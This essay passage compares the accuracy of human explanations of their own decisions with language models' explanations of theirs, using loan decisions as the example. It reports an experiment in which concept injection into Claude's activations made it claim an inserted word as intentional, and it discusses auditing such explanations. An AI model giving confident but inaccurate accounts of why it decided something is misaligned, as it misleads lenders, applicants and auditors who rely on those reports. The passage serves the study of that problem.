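People also give confident but mistaken accounts of their own decisions. Šekrst and Geld review the evidence, starting with a 1977 paper by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgments, so they infer an explanation from the situation and from general beliefs about how such decisions are made. A language model that explains a loan refusal from general knowledge about lending would be doing much the same.

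In 2005, Johansson and colleagues demonstrated what they called choice blindness. They asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then sometimes secretly swapped the chosen picture for the other one. Many participants failed to notice and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. A later analysis found few systematic differences in wording between these explanations and explanations of real choices.

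Lindsey ran a similar test on Claude Opus 4.1, inserting the word "bread" into one of its replies, where it made no sense. When he asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But if he also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. Unlike many participants' answers about the faces, the model's answer seems to have depended on its earlier internal state. But someone who altered that state could make the model claim a word it had not chosen.

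An operator might conclude that it is unfair to reject a model's explanation because it might be wrong, when a loan officer may also be wrong about why he refused someone. Plunkett and colleagues provide some support for this view. The highest correlation they found in research on people's reports of their own preference weights was about 0.80, not far above the 0.74 and 0.75 that their trained models achieved.

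But the human evidence is mixed. Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had compared individuals' reports with effects measured across groups, a comparison that can't show what any one person knew. In a 2021 study of choice blindness, Rebouillat and colleagues found that people combined internal evidence about their decision with what the researchers told them, and that misleading feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak. Ericsson and Simon distinguished reports of what people were attending to during a task, which can be reliable, from explanations that require inference. For example, a loan officer may remember correctly that he looked at the missed payments and still be wrong about whether they were the reason for his decision.

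People's reports also have a track record. Šekrst and Geld give the example of someone who says cilantro tastes like soap to her. Others believe her because people are generally reliable about how things taste. If she adds that this is why she left the restaurant early, they have more reason to doubt her. Psychologists have spent decades finding out which kinds of human reports to trust, while the tests of language models cover only a few artificial tasks.

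People can be wrong when they explain their own decisions, which is a reason to check their explanations as well as a machine's. Johansson and colleagues could tell that participants were wrong because the researchers had recorded the original choices. A lender can likewise compare any explanation, whether from a loan officer or a model, with an independent record of the decision. It can also rerun the model on altered data, so it has less excuse for accepting the model's explanation unchecked than the loan officer's.

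### From an activation to a sentence in a letter

Suppose the lender wants to tell an applicant, "Your missed payments were the main reason for our decision," based on a description of the model's activations. It would first have to confirm that the state described concerns missed payments, since the same state might also respond to an overdrawn account or to a manager's remark that she was unreliable. The lender would then have to suppress the state, rerun the model on her file and see whether the decision changed. To call missed payments the main reason, it would also have to compare the effect with those of other states.

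Few lenders could report a model's internal process to applicants. A lender that rents a model usually has no access to its activations, and the natural language autoencoders in Anthropic's study each read only one layer, or stage, of a model's processing. The lender would also need to know how often such descriptions are wrong about loan decisions, which error rates for planted concepts or fictional characters don't measure.

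As with the branch manager's note, the lender could support the sentence more easily by comparing how often the model refuses the applicant with and without the missed payments on her file. It would have to test the other facts in the same way before calling the missed payments the main reason, but it would not need the activations.

Activations are more useful for finding influences the lender would not have thought to test. If the descriptions kept mentioning a nationality that appeared nowhere in an applicant's file, an auditor would have reason to look for what suggested it, such as the applicant's name or spelling. The lender could change that detail and run the model again. If the refusal rate fell, the applicant would have a concrete reason to contest the decision.
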